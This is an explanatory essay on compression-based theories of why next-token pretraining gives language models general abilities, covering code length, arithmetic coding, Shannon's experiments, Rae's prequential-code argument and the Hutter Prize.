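# Compression-based arguments for why next-token pretraining yields general capabilities

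## What next-token pretraining optimises and what has to be explained

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. The first stage of building one is next-token pretraining. Developers take a very large body of text, split it into tokens (words or fragments of words), and adjust the network's weights, its internal numbers, so that it gives high probability to each token given the tokens before it. These adjustments reduce a number called the loss, which is lower when the network gives the actual next tokens higher probability.

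People want pretrained models to translate, write working programs and answer questions that nobody put in the training text. No term in the loss refers to any of these abilities, yet they tend to improve as the loss falls. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, devoted a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley to this puzzle. *An Observation on Generalization* (Kim, 2024), a set of slides on the talk, contrasts supervised and unsupervised learning. In supervised learning, the training goal matches the wanted ability, such as labelling photographs, and theorems bound how much worse performance can be on new examples. In unsupervised learning, which includes pretraining, developers optimise one objective for the sake of a different one, and those theorems do not help. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory of language models, still calls the theoretical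 understanding "nascent" compared with the engineering success.

One family of explanations starts from the observation that the loss is, quite literally, a file size.

### Loss as code length

Suppose a toy model processes the text "The cat sat", split into the tokens "The", " cat" and " sat" (tokenizers usually attach the space to the word that follows). At each step, the model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 to four candidate tokens. "The" has probability 1/2, " cat" has 1/4, and " sat" is the first of the two candidates with 1/8.

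Someone wants to send this text to a friend who has a copy of the same model. They agree on a codeword for each candidate: 0 for the most likely, 10 for the next, and 110 and 111 for the other two. In *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) use the same four codewords to illustrate a prefix code, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can always tell where each one ends. The message is 010110, which takes 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. At the usual eight bits per character, the text would take 88 bits.

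In general, a token to which the model gives probability p takes log2(1/p) bits to encode. The reason is the Kraft inequality, by which a prefix code with codeword lengths l₁, l₂, … exists only if the sum of 2^(−l) over all codewords is at most 1. The codeword 0 uses half of this allowed total, and the codeword 10 uses a quarter. Probabilities also have to sum to 1, so a model that favours one token must take probability from the others, just as a code that shortens one codeword must lengthen others. Each probability distribution therefore fixes a set of code lengths. If the toy model had given " sat" a probability of 1/1024, the word would have taken ten bits instead of three.

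The loss is the average of these costs over the N tokens of a text:

loss = (1/N) · Σ log2(1/p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

The loss for "The cat sat" is 2 bits per token. Software libraries often use the natural logarithm, which only changes the unit. Text is partly unpredictable, so the loss can't be reduced to zero. Shannon's source coding theorem of 1948 shows that the lowest possible average code length is the entropy of the source that produces the text, so training can remove only the loss above that entropy.

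Bits per token are a poor basis for comparing models, because models split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits "The cat sat" into three tokens at two bits each, and a second splits it into six tokens at one bit each. The second model's loss per token is half the first's, though both need six bits for the sentence. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides the code length of a text by its number of characters to get bits per character (BPC), which is 6/11, or about 0.55, for both models. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) writes BPC as the loss per token times a factor that depends on the tokenizer. For the first model, this product is 2 × 3/11.

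An ability such as addition can have very little effect on the pretraining loss, which makes it harder to explain why training produces it. Suppose a model needs 2,000 bits to encode a document of a thousand tokens, one of which is the last digit of a sum. A model that cannot add, and spreads its probability evenly over the ten digits, needs 3.3 bits for that token, while a model that adds correctly needs almost none. Addition therefore saves less than 0.2 per cent of the total, and slightly better prediction of commas could save as much.

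### From predictor to compressor, and back

Real models' probabilities are rarely powers of two, and rounding every codeword up to a whole number of bits would waste space. Arithmetic coding avoids this by encoding the whole text as one number between 0 and 1. The coder divides the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces whose widths are the model's probabilities for the first token, keeps the piece for the actual token, and repeats the process within that piece for each later token. In the example, the interval shrinks to [0, 0.5), then to [0.25, 0.375), then to [0.34375, 0.359375). Its final width is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64, and the coder sends enough binary digits to identify a number inside it. (The lower end, 0.34375, is 0.010110 in binary, which matches the earlier message.) The receiver runs the same model, makes the same divisions and identifies each token by finding which piece contains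 the number. This recovers the text exactly, with an overhead of at most two bits for the entire text, however long.

Any predictor can thus be used as a lossless compressor, and better predictors produce smaller files. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, this way. It compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3 per cent of its original size, compared with 32.3 per cent for the common compression program gzip, though Chinchilla had an advantage because its training text included Wikipedia. Pretraining lowers the expected size of such a file, so Delétang and colleagues describe ordinary language-model training as already having a maximum-compression objective.

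Turning a compressor into a predictor is harder than the reverse. A compressor can serve as a rough predictor by appending each candidate to the text so far, compressing the result, and favouring the candidate that adds the fewest bits. Delétang and colleagues tried this with gzip on an encyclopedia article about the House of Lords. Gzip's continuations were jumbled letters, while Chinchilla's read like English.

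In *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (October 2026), Mazor, Morgan and Pass prove a previously missing equivalence between efficient next-token prediction and efficient monotone compression. A compressor is monotone if it preserves alphabetical order, so that whenever one text comes before another, its code does too. An efficient next-token predictor whose expected code length is within δ bits of the best possible yields, by arithmetic coding, an efficient monotone compressor within δ + 2 bits. Conversely, an efficient monotone compressor within δ bits yields a predictor within δ bits. The converse construction feeds random bits to the decompressor, which then produces each text with probability at least 2^(−L), where L is the length of the text's code. Because order is preserved, the random strings that lead to texts with the same opening form a contiguous range. Two binary searches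 find the ends of that range, its length gives the probability of the opening, and ratios of these probabilities give the next-token probabilities.

Without monotonicity, the second half, from good compressor to good predictor, fails if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, and much of cryptography depends on them. For example, a file might consist of a long scrambled string followed by the short key that generates it. A compressor can store the key alone, but a predictor working from left to right reaches the string before the key and has to encode every bit of it. The slogan "compression is prediction" is therefore slightly too strong. The arguments about pretraining need the other half, from good predictor to good compressor, which doesn't require monotonicity.

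### Programs and models as descriptions

A code length computed in this way depends on both the text and the model. Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), removes the dependence on a model by using the length of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* gives the example of a 10,000-bit sequence that repeats 0001. A one-line program can print it, so its complexity is tiny. For 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the shortest program almost certainly just quotes the sequence. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant, which matters little for long data. A more serious limitation is that no program can find the shortest program for every input, so K(x) can serve as an ideal in an argument, but nobody can determine it from a trained network.

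A two-part code is a practical stand-in. It pays first for a model and then for the data given that model, and one looks for the model that makes the total as small as possible:

L(H) + L(D | H)

Here H is the model, or hypothesis, and D is the data. The first term is the number of bits needed to write down the model, and the second is the number needed to reconstruct the data given the model. Grünwald's example is a table of heights from which someone dropped an object, with the time each fall took. One can write out all the times, or write down the formula for falling bodies once and then only the small deviations from it. The sum also penalises needlessly complex models. A polynomial of high enough degree passes exactly through any set of points, but its coefficients then take more bits to write down than the errors it removes.

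Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the weights and the compressed Wikipedia file together are about 140 times as large as the gigabyte of text they encode. Huang and colleagues treat the size of the weights as negligible once the model compresses enough text, which Delétang and colleagues estimate would take terabytes. Whether a language model compresses its training data well therefore depends on whether the weights are counted. Rae's argument instead uses the prequential code, which encodes each item with a model trained on the earlier items and never sends the weights.

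### Where the abilities show up

A base model is a model that has been pretrained but not trained further. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, because lists of questions are also common in text. Post-training is the training that follows pretraining. It uses either examples of wanted answers or reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding the model each time a program it has written passes its tests. A downstream task is one that people test or use a model on but that pretraining did not explicitly train it to do, such as solving school arithmetic word problems.

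Compression arguments mainly concern base models. Huang and colleagues point out that a fine-tuned model is no longer a general-purpose compressor, because it estimates the next token only for text in the form of query and response. They left fine-tuned models out of their main comparison, and added that a model is commonly believed to acquire its intelligence in pretraining and change little afterwards. This belief matters because if post-training creates an ability, rather than bringing out one the base model already had, the compression of pretraining text does not explain it.

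### Three claims that often run together

The equivalence of prediction and compression is a theorem, within the limits just given. It relates probabilities to code lengths and holds equally for a model of English and a model of dice throws, so it implies nothing about whether a model can translate or do arithmetic.

The claim that models which compress text better also do better on downstream tasks has to be tested empirically. Huang and colleagues compared 31 public models on 12 benchmarks and found a correlation of about −0.95 between bits per character (BPC) and average score in each of three areas (negative because fewer bits go with higher scores). Other evidence is less consistent. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined existing data on whether the pretraining losses of small models predict the task performance of larger ones,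 and found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39 per cent of cases. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work in which loss and capability correspond across architectures and even tokenizers, as long as the pretraining data stay the same.

The claim that compression explains a model's abilities is causal, so a high correlation between loss and scores does not settle it. Larger networks trained for longer on more text have lower losses and higher scores, and these would be correlated even if the extra size produced each of them separately. The idea that compression is linked to intelligence is much older than language models. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces it from Shannon, through Mahoney's 1999 proposal to use text compression as a test of intelligence, to the Hutter Prize of 2006, which pays for compressing Wikipedia. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) summarises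 the prize's premise as the claim that the ability to compress is equivalent to intelligence. Mazor and colleagues proved that prediction and monotone compression are equivalent, but they still call the link to intelligence a hypothesis. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) treat it as an open question which notion of compression, "if any", explains why large networks perform well on unseen data.

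"Compression" has several meanings. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) describes training as lossy compression, in which the network keeps some of the information in its training data and discards the rest. The arguments of Rae and Sutskever are about the number of bits needed to restore the data exactly, so evidence for one sense is not automatically evidence for the other.

Researchers accept the theorem but disagree about the empirical and causal claims. Jack Rae, a machine-learning researcher, goes furthest, treating compression and intelligence as synonyms in a talk summarised in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025). Sutskever bases his argument on what a good compressor gains by compressing two data sets together, in a talk covered by The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning*. Some critics answer that compression is not sufficient for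 intelligence, and others that total code length is the wrong quantity. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), for example, proposes measuring only the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from the data.

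## The argument that predicting text well requires knowledge and reasoning

The oldest version of the argument starts from how people predict text. Someone guessing the next word of a sentence uses what they know about language and the world, and sometimes has to reason. A machine that predicted equally well would presumably need much of the same knowledge. Claude Shannon measured how well people predict text decades before anyone trained a large language model.

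### Shannon's guessing experiments

Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), had a person guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, and supplied the right letter after each mistake. The person guessed 89 of 129 letters and spaces correctly. Most of the mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations were possible. Shannon then replaced each correctly guessed character with a dash. This version contains as much information as the original, because an "identical twin" who always makes the same guesses could fill in the dashes. The twin plays the same role as the friend's copy of the model in the "The cat sat" example.

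In another version, the person kept guessing until they found the right character, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. The first guess was right for 79 of 102 characters, and the second for 8 more. The twin could turn these numbers back into the text by making the same guesses, so the text can't contain more information than the numbers do. If qᵢ is the share of characters found on guess i, the entropy per character is therefore at most Σ qᵢ log2(1/qᵢ).

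Guess counts don't determine the entropy. Suppose a reader guesses three-quarters of the letters on the first try and the rest on the second. If there are always two candidates, with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, the entropy is 0.81 bits per letter. If instead half the letters are certain and the other half each have two equally likely candidates, the entropy is 0.5 bits per letter. Shannon proved that, for given guess counts, the entropy is lowest when the candidates at each point are equally likely, as in the second case, and this gave him a lower bound.

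Shannon applied both bounds to samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. When the subject knew the preceding 100 letters, the first guess was right 80 times in 100, and the bounds put the entropy between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. A predictor that uses only letter frequencies needs 4.03 bits. The range is rough, since a hundred trials leave a lot of sampling error and the proof of the lower bound assumes an ideal predictor. In *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, Cover and King (1978) had subjects bet on the next letter at odds of 27 for 1, so the bets showed how confident the subjects were as well as which letter they expected.

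Shannon credited his subjects with an enormous knowledge of the statistics of the language. He mentioned words, idioms, clichés and grammar, but not facts about the world. In the Jefferson trials the subject could also consult a dictionary and tables of letter frequencies. The experiments therefore show that a reader's knowledge reduces the number of bits needed to encode a text, but they don't show how much of that reduction comes from understanding what the text is about.

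### Mahoney's case for compression as a test of AI

In *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2006), Matt Mahoney explicitly linked prediction to intelligence. Mahoney is a computer scientist who runs a public ranking of programs that compress Wikipedia, the text also used for the Hutter Prize. He pointed out that a good compressor has to give "roses are red" a shorter code than "roses are rod" or "roses red are". People tell these apart using rules of language and knowledge of the world, and a compressor has to make the same distinctions somehow.

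He then argued that a perfect model of text would pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Let P(s) be the probability that people would produce the string s. A machine that can compute P for every string can also compute the probability of an answer a to a question q:

P(a | q) = P(qa) / P(q)

The machine can then draw its answers from this distribution. Its answers would follow the same distribution as a person's, so the judge could not tell the machine from a person. Mahoney argued that differences between people only help the machine, because the judge will expect some variation.

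Mahoney answered the objection that people understand text very well but are very bad at compressing files. He replied that the hard part for a machine is finding the probabilities, and that turning them into codewords is easy. People estimate probabilities well, but their estimates shift as they learn and forget, so they cannot reproduce the exact numbers that decoding requires.

Mahoney wrote that it was an open question whether a machine could get such a model from raw text. He was hopeful, since a blind person can learn from others that the sky is blue and then answer questions about it correctly. A larger gap is that the argument covers only a machine that has P exactly, and leaves open what a machine with a good approximation can do. It also implies only that the machine would give the answers people would give, including their mistakes.

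### Branwen and the last bits

The essayist Gwern Branwen took up the question of approximation in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written after OpenAI released GPT-3, then the largest language model ever trained. He describes what a model learns as its loss falls, in rough figures per character:

| Bits per character | What the model has picked up |
|---|---|
| 8 | nothing; every byte is equally likely |
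| about 5 | frequencies of letters and spaces |
| 3 to 4 | spelling, punctuation, plurals |
| below 3 | which words occur near each other |
| about 2 | word order that makes sense, as in "Jefferson was President after Washington" |
| 1 to 2 | a few sentences at a time that sound human |

A model learns the simple regularities first because it gets practice at them with almost every character. What remains is rarer and harder to predict. Branwen gives the example "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that doesn't connect names with pronouns, and picks "he" or "she" at random, wastes one bit. Spread over the 73 characters of the sentence, this is only about 0.014 bits per character, yet any reader would notice the wrong pronoun. Branwen estimates that remembering ten sentences later whether someone in the text is alive or dead saves even less,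 under a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

He puts human performance at about 0.7 bits per character, and argues that the gap between models and people contains everything the models still get wrong, including knowing that ice cream in a freezer will freeze, following an argument to its conclusion, and working out what each of a dozen scheming dinner guests believes about the others. "The last bits are deepest", he writes. A model that closed the gap would predict every text as well as a person does, and he asks on what grounds anyone could then deny that it understands.

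*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts how fast loss falls with more training data from two measurable properties of a language: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how much the uncertainty about the next token shrinks as the preceding context grows. The second is essentially what Shannon measured with his Jefferson samples. If these two properties are enough to predict how fast loss falls, distant context matters a great deal to what a model gains from more data, as Branwen supposed. However, a model can use distant context without reasoning about it, for instance by assigning a higher probability to a name that has already appeared.

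### Sutskever's detective novel

In *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), the transcript of a conversation with Nvidia's Jensen Huang the day after GPT-4's release, Sutskever calls text "a projection of the world". People with hopes and motives do things and then write about them, and the writing carries traces of what produced it. He argues that a model has to represent that process to compress the correlations between words really well, even though on the surface it learns only the correlations.

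His example is a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together and announces, "The criminal is ...", and the next word is a name. Predicting that name well requires working out who committed the crime. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) explain in *Why We Care About Understanding* that guessing "the butler" from superficial knowledge is not enough, because an accurate guess requires some grasp of the particular lies and motives in this book.

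Predicting the culprit's name in a detective novel can require solving the crime, but solving it lowers the loss very little. Suppose the novel has 100,000 tokens and eight equally plausible suspects. A model that uses only the list of characters needs three bits to encode the culprit's name. Solving the crime saves at most those three bits, or 0.00003 bits per token over the book. Understanding the plot would also save bits in earlier chapters, but the final deduction adds very little to that total. A model trained on reviews that reveal a famous novel's ending may also be able to name the culprit without deducing anything.

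Sutskever made a stronger claim in a March 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Patel suggested that a model trained to predict human writing could at best match human performance. Sutskever answered that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token", including the thoughts and feelings of the people who wrote the text. He argued that a model that understood how people's characteristics lead to their behaviour might extrapolate to what a hypothetical person with far greater insight than anyone in the data would write. He said this should work "to a pretty decent degree", but gave no evidence for the extrapolation.

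### When prediction is harder than writing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, gives a different reason for thinking that human ability sets no ceiling. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he imagines a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The person who made the list could pick 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,633. A model reading from left to right sees 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict what comes next. Nobody knows a practical way to do this when the primes are large enough, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect GPT models to manage it. The example of compressors that predict poorly has the same asymmetry, because the scrambled string comes before its key.

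More ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. Scientists writing a paper's results section have already seen what happened in the experiment, but a model has to predict it. A writer may spend days revising an essay, while a model has a fixed number of computing steps for each token. Yudkowsky also argues that people can make errors without understanding why, but predicting which error a particular person will make requires detailed knowledge of that person. Like an actor, a model can reproduce a person's mistakes without being as error-prone as that person.

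He concludes that the models' training task is "harder than being an actual human", but commenters on the post objected. How hard a task is depends on how well it has to be done. Predicting the internet perfectly is certainly harder than anything people do, but no model will manage it, and being human has no obvious score for comparison. The critics did accept that the loss can keep falling after a model reaches human ability, so training continues to reward improvement beyond that point. This more modest conclusion is enough to answer Patel's question.

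Even a perfect predictor would not necessarily know everything. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) describes how people once hoped to type "The solution to alignment is:" and have a good enough model complete it with a real solution. (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.) Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write after a prompt. People usually write the right answer after "5 + 4 =", but for a problem that nobody has solved, they write whatever solutions they have proposed so far.

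### How strong the pressure is

Suppose one token in 1,000 turns on an inference. Without the inference, a model gives the right token a probability of 0.25, at a cost of 2 bits. With it the probability rises to 0.95, and the cost drops to 0.07 bits. The saving is

log2(0.95 / 0.25) ≈ 1.93 bits

on that token, and about 0.002 bits per token on average. So there is some pressure towards inference but, as with the last digit of a sum, it is weak: raising the probability of each of 50 commas from 0.50 to 0.514 would save just as much.

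The main objection to this line of argument is that a model might lower its loss by memorising more facts, or by matching each writer's style more closely, and never learn to infer anything. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) distinguishes the training objective from what a model learns while approaching it. The objective has no loopholes, because the lowest possible loss requires all the information that helps prediction. Before it reaches that loss, though, the model is "free to learn all kinds of memorizing and surface correlations".

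Branwen anticipated the objection. "Neural nets are lazy", he wrote, and memorised fragments are the quickest thing to learn and the easiest to store. His reply depends on scale. A network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up, so memorising is simpler on a small data set. But the number of possible sums grows quickly with the number of digits, from 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers to 8.1 billion pairs of five-digit numbers, and one method of carrying digits covers them all. With enough examples, learning to add becomes the simplest way to predict the sums.

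The 0.002 bits per token also add up. In a trillion tokens of text, one in 1,000 is a billion tokens, and saving 1.93 bits on each reduces the total by about 240 megabytes. A model has to learn a general ability to infer only once to make all of these savings, while a table of memorised answers needs a new entry for each case. As evidence that varied training data can favour general ability over memorisation, Branwen cites video-game experiments. Programs trained on hundreds of levels mastered those levels and got worse at others, but they began to cope with unseen levels once they had trained on thousands. Those programs learned from rewards, so the parallel with text is suggestive at best.

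Mahoney had expected more data to have the opposite effect. He kept his benchmark to one gigabyte partly because a much larger collection would let a program judge a sentence by counting how often it occurs, without using grammar or meaning. Both men have a point, because more text makes more phrases common enough to count but also brings in more cases that no count covers. More text therefore increases the need for general methods only where there are more possible cases than the text can cover, as in arithmetic and most long arguments.

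The argument does not show when a model will predict text well enough to have these abilities. *larger language models may disappoint you*, a reply to enthusiasts such as Branwen, grants that a perfect predictor would be intelligent, but objects that this gives no idea of when an affordable model might come close enough. Branwen had already acknowledged this problem. He called the pretraining thesis "logically impeccable" but said it had never convinced him, because training might have needed more text than exists, or stalled on surface features. GPT-3 changed his mind, though he knew of nobody who had predicted in numbers what it would be able to do. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect abilities at some level of loss, but experiments are needed to find that level.

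### How far models are from the entropy of text

*Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) collects some recent compression results in bits per byte, which for English text is nearly the same as bits per character. On excerpts from the Pile, a public collection that includes web pages, books, scientific papers and program code, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights reaches 0.54 and DeepSeek V3 reaches 0.55. On Wikipedia, language models trained on modest hardware reach 0.85, compared with 2.58 for gzip.

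The 0.54 figure is below both Shannon's lower bound and the 0.7 that Branwen gave for people, but it isn't comparable with either. Shannon's subjects guessed English prose written with only 26 letters and a space. Adding capitals and punctuation adds about 0.25 bits per character, according to Mahoney, who put the entropy of Shannon's kind of text at about 1 bit. On the other hand, the Pile includes program code, which is often much more repetitive than prose, and some of the Pile may have been in the models' training data. A fair comparison would need people to play Shannon's game on the same excerpts.

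The 0.54 bits are only an upper limit on the entropy, and no one knows how much further a better model could lower that limit. Badger and Neligeorge say that estimating the entropy accurately with models of this kind is currently infeasible because of the computation required. Without a lower limit, it is unclear whether the remaining gap involves a great deal of reasoning or almost nothing but chance.

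Sutskever and Branwen, the argument's two best-known advocates, have become less satisfied with the results of low loss. In his second interview with Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*, November 2025), Sutskever says that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Branwen has since written a long essay on why language models lack truly flexible, human-like intelligence. *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI*, by Goedecke, discusses that essay and Branwen's proposal for training models that would have such intelligence.

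## Rae's argument: the shortest description of the training data

Jack Rae's version of the argument is about the training data as a whole, whereas Shannon and Branwen looked at what it takes to predict particular letters and words. He presented it in February 2023 in "Compression for AGI", a talk at a Stanford seminar on machine-learning systems. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities.) At the time, Rae led a team at OpenAI. He had earlier led the language-model group at DeepMind whose work included Chinchilla.

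Fu (2023) posted Rae's abstract in *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*. In it, Rae presents the hypothesis that statistical models learn "more fundamental and general capabilities" from their source data when they compress it better. He dates the hypothesis back more than 70 years and writes that large pretrained models "are beginning to validate" it. He also planned to discuss "persistent limitations" to expect on the way to optimal compression.

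As summarized in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Rae's evidence was that large language models compress text better than gzip and even programs built for the Hutter Prize. The obvious difficulty is again the size of the weights, since a 100-gigabyte model does not look like a short description.

### Why a short description should generalise

The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, is to choose the model that gives the shortest two-part code. According to *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026), this puts reusable regularities into the model and leaves whatever is peculiar to one item in the remainder.

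Writing out the plurals of 10,000 English nouns separately might take 10 bits per noun, or 100,000 bits. The rule "add -s" might take 100 bits, and 200 exceptions at 25 bits each would take another 5,000, for a total of 5,100 bits. Unlike the written-out plurals, the rule also gives a plural for a noun that was never on the list.

A short rule that fits the data is unlikely to fit by luck, because there are few short rules. Suppose a rule of at most 100 bits gives the right plural for 1,000 nouns picked at random. There are fewer than 2^101 rules that short. A rule that is wrong for at least a tenth of all nouns would pass this test with probability at most 0.9^1000, or about 2^(−152). The chance that even one such rule passes is therefore below 2^(−51). This guarantee holds only for nouns picked in the same way, so it gives no reason to expect the rule to work for verbs.

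The same count is useless for a large network. A 100-gigabyte model is 800 billion bits long, and there are so many possible models of that length that many bad ones would fit any realistic data set. Classical statistics accordingly predicts that a more complex model may fit its training data better but will do worse on new data, which *Learning is Forgetting* cites as the trade-off between bias and variance. Large language models do not follow this pattern.

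*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a system that minimises its loss automatically achieves the minimum description length. This does not follow, because the loss measures only the second part of a two-part code. A network could lower its loss by adding weights that take more bits to encode than they save.

One could try to store the weights in fewer bits. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) examines Pythia, a family of public language models, using an estimate of complexity based on how much the weights can change before the loss gets worse. Models with higher estimates were harder to compress, and when the weights were stored with less precision, the relationship was close to linear over much of training. A network's nominal size therefore overstates how much information it holds. But storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 would only cut the 800 billion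 bits to 200 billion, still far more than the plain text of most data sets.

### Sending the training run instead of the weights

Suppose Alice wants to send a data set to Bob, as in *A compression perspective on curriculum learning* (2025). Under a prequential code, she sends the program that trains a model, rather than the trained model itself. The program includes the random seed that fixes the untrained weights. They then proceed as follows.

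1. Alice and Bob both run the program and get the same untrained network.
2. Alice encodes the first batch of text by arithmetic coding, using this network's probabilities, and sends the code.
3. Bob has the same probabilities, so he can decode the batch.
4. Both train their networks on that batch. They make the same adjustments and still have identical weights.
5. Alice encodes the second batch with the improved network, and so on to the end.

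When they finish, Bob has the full text and the trained model, though Alice never sent the weights. The weights add nothing to the length of her message because the program and the text determine them. Both computers must reproduce every probability exactly, a requirement that, according to Mahoney, makes people bad compressors.

*Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models* (2024) states this as a theorem and credits the proof to Rae. If each batch has B tokens and the average loss on batch t is L_t, measured before the network trains on it, then the whole description takes

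length of the training program + Σ B · L_t

bits. The sum is the area under the training curve, the graph of loss against the number of tokens processed. The program that trains a language model is tiny compared with the text, so this area is almost the entire cost.

For example, suppose a model trains on 100 million tokens. Its loss is 10 bits per token for the first million, and after n tokens it is

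2 + 8 · (n/10⁶)^(−1/2)

bits. The first million tokens cost 10 million bits. For the other 99 million, the constant 2 contributes 198 million bits. The falling part contributes 8 × 2 × (√100 − √1) = 144 million. The total is 352 million bits, or 3.52 bits per token, compared with 1,600 million bits if Alice sent each token as a plain 16-bit number. By the end the loss is down to 2.8 bits, but Alice also has to pay for the early tokens, which she sent when the model was still bad at predicting.

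This calculation doesn't include the network's size. If the network had 100 gigabytes of weights, sending them would take 500 times as many bits as sending the plain text, while the prequential code would still take 352 million bits plus the program.

| How Alice sends the 100 million tokens | Cost in millions of bits |
|---|---|
| Plain 16-bit numbers | 1,600 |
| A program with the plain text stored inside it | about 1,600 |
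| 100 gigabytes of trained weights, then the encoded text | over 800,000 |
| Prequential code, with the loss curve above | 352 |
| Prequential code, with a loss of 2.8 from the second million on | 287 |

The last two rows describe models that end with the same loss. One of them gets there much sooner, so Alice encodes fewer tokens at the high early loss and saves 65 million bits. In Rae's argument, a model that learns faster therefore gives a shorter description. *Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models* adds that larger networks usually have a smaller area under the loss curve. Adding weights can thus shorten the description, even though it would lengthen the first part of a two-part code that sends the weights in full.

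A lookup table containing the text would predict every token perfectly, and the area under its loss curve would be zero, but it would save no bits because Alice would have to send the text as part of the program. A network that only memorises what it has read doesn't do much better, because each token is encoded before the network has trained on it. Memorising saves bits only when a passage comes up again, as a standard software licence does in thousands of code files.

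For the same reason, the theorem applies only to the first pass through the data. The loss may be much lower on a second pass, but Bob already has the text by then, so the lower loss saves no bits.

### What the Hutter Prize charges for

The Hutter Prize uses a stricter count that includes the size of the programs. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist now at Google DeepMind, launched the prize with 50,000 euros, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Marcus Hutter*. Entrants compress enwik9, a fixed gigabyte of Wikipedia. CoRecursive, a programming podcast, quotes the rule that the compressor and the self-extracting compressed archive must total less than 110,793,128 bytes, which is about 0.89 bits for each byte of the original.

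Chinchilla's 8.3 per cent in the experiment by Delétang and colleagues corresponds to 83 megabytes, well under that limit, but including its 140 gigabytes of weights would make the entry over 1,200 times too large. The prequential code doesn't remove the need to count the weights here, because Chinchilla learned from a huge collection of other text, and Bob could rebuild the weights only if Alice sent him all of that text too. *Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models* makes the same distinction between describing the training data, where the weights are not counted, and using an already trained model to compress some other file, where they are. So the claim that language models beat the prize's compressors is true only if the weights are left out, and Rae's argument justifies leaving them out only for the data the model was trained on.

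In *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* (2026), Branwen criticises the rule that counts the program's size toward the score. He accepts that the rule is an elegant way to stop entrants from hiding the answers in the program, but argues that it excludes the large models that have driven progress in AI. A model that is one terabyte larger and saves 0.01 bits per byte makes up for its extra size only after about 800 terabytes of text, and the prize uses one gigabyte. He writes that the contest has had almost no visible influence on mainstream research in 20 years.

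An entrant could submit a program that builds an untrained network and trains it while compressing, so that the weights don't add to the size of the entry. Fabrice Bellard's nncp does this, and Branwen reports that a version with 56 million weights, running on one graphics processor, beat the strong conventional compressor CMIX on enwik9. But the prize allows roughly one processor core and less than 10 gigabytes of memory. These limits, and the small amount of text to learn from, exclude large networks even when their weights don't count toward the size.

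Branwen proposes to replace the penalty for model size with a test on text that doesn't exist yet. Entrants would train on today's Wikipedia, then predict the next month's or year's edits within a fixed computing budget. They would also receive the current champion's predictions and score only for improving on them. Nobody can memorise future edits, so model size would no longer matter. The prequential code protects against cheating in the same way, because the model must predict each passage before seeing it.

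### Learning inside the prompt

A trained language model can learn a new task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* treats it as a second case of prequential coding, with the examples in the prompt replacing the training batches.

Suppose a prompt lists pairs of numbers in which the second is always double the first plus one, and the model initially assigns equal probability to 16 possible answers. A model that never inferred the rule would need 4 bits to encode each answer, or 20 bits for five examples. A model that inferred it after two examples might need 4 bits for the first answer, 3 for the second, and 0.2 for each of the rest, or 7.6 bits in total. The total is again the area under a curve, but the horizontal axis is now the position in the prompt.

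Pretraining lowers this area averaged over all the sequences in the training text. It therefore rewards the network for learning quickly from whatever comes earlier in the sequence. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* argues that this also favours simple rules over complicated ones that merely fit the examples. If D is the list of examples, T the learner (here the pretrained network) and p the rule it has worked out by the end of D, then, up to small terms,

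K(p) + K(D | p) ≤ prequential code length of D + K(T)

because anyone who has D and T can run the learner and obtain p. The left side is the length of a two-part code for the examples, with p as the model. K(T) is very large, but it's the same for every prompt. A learner that reaches low costs quickly on many different prompts can't be using a long, specially fitted rule for each of them.

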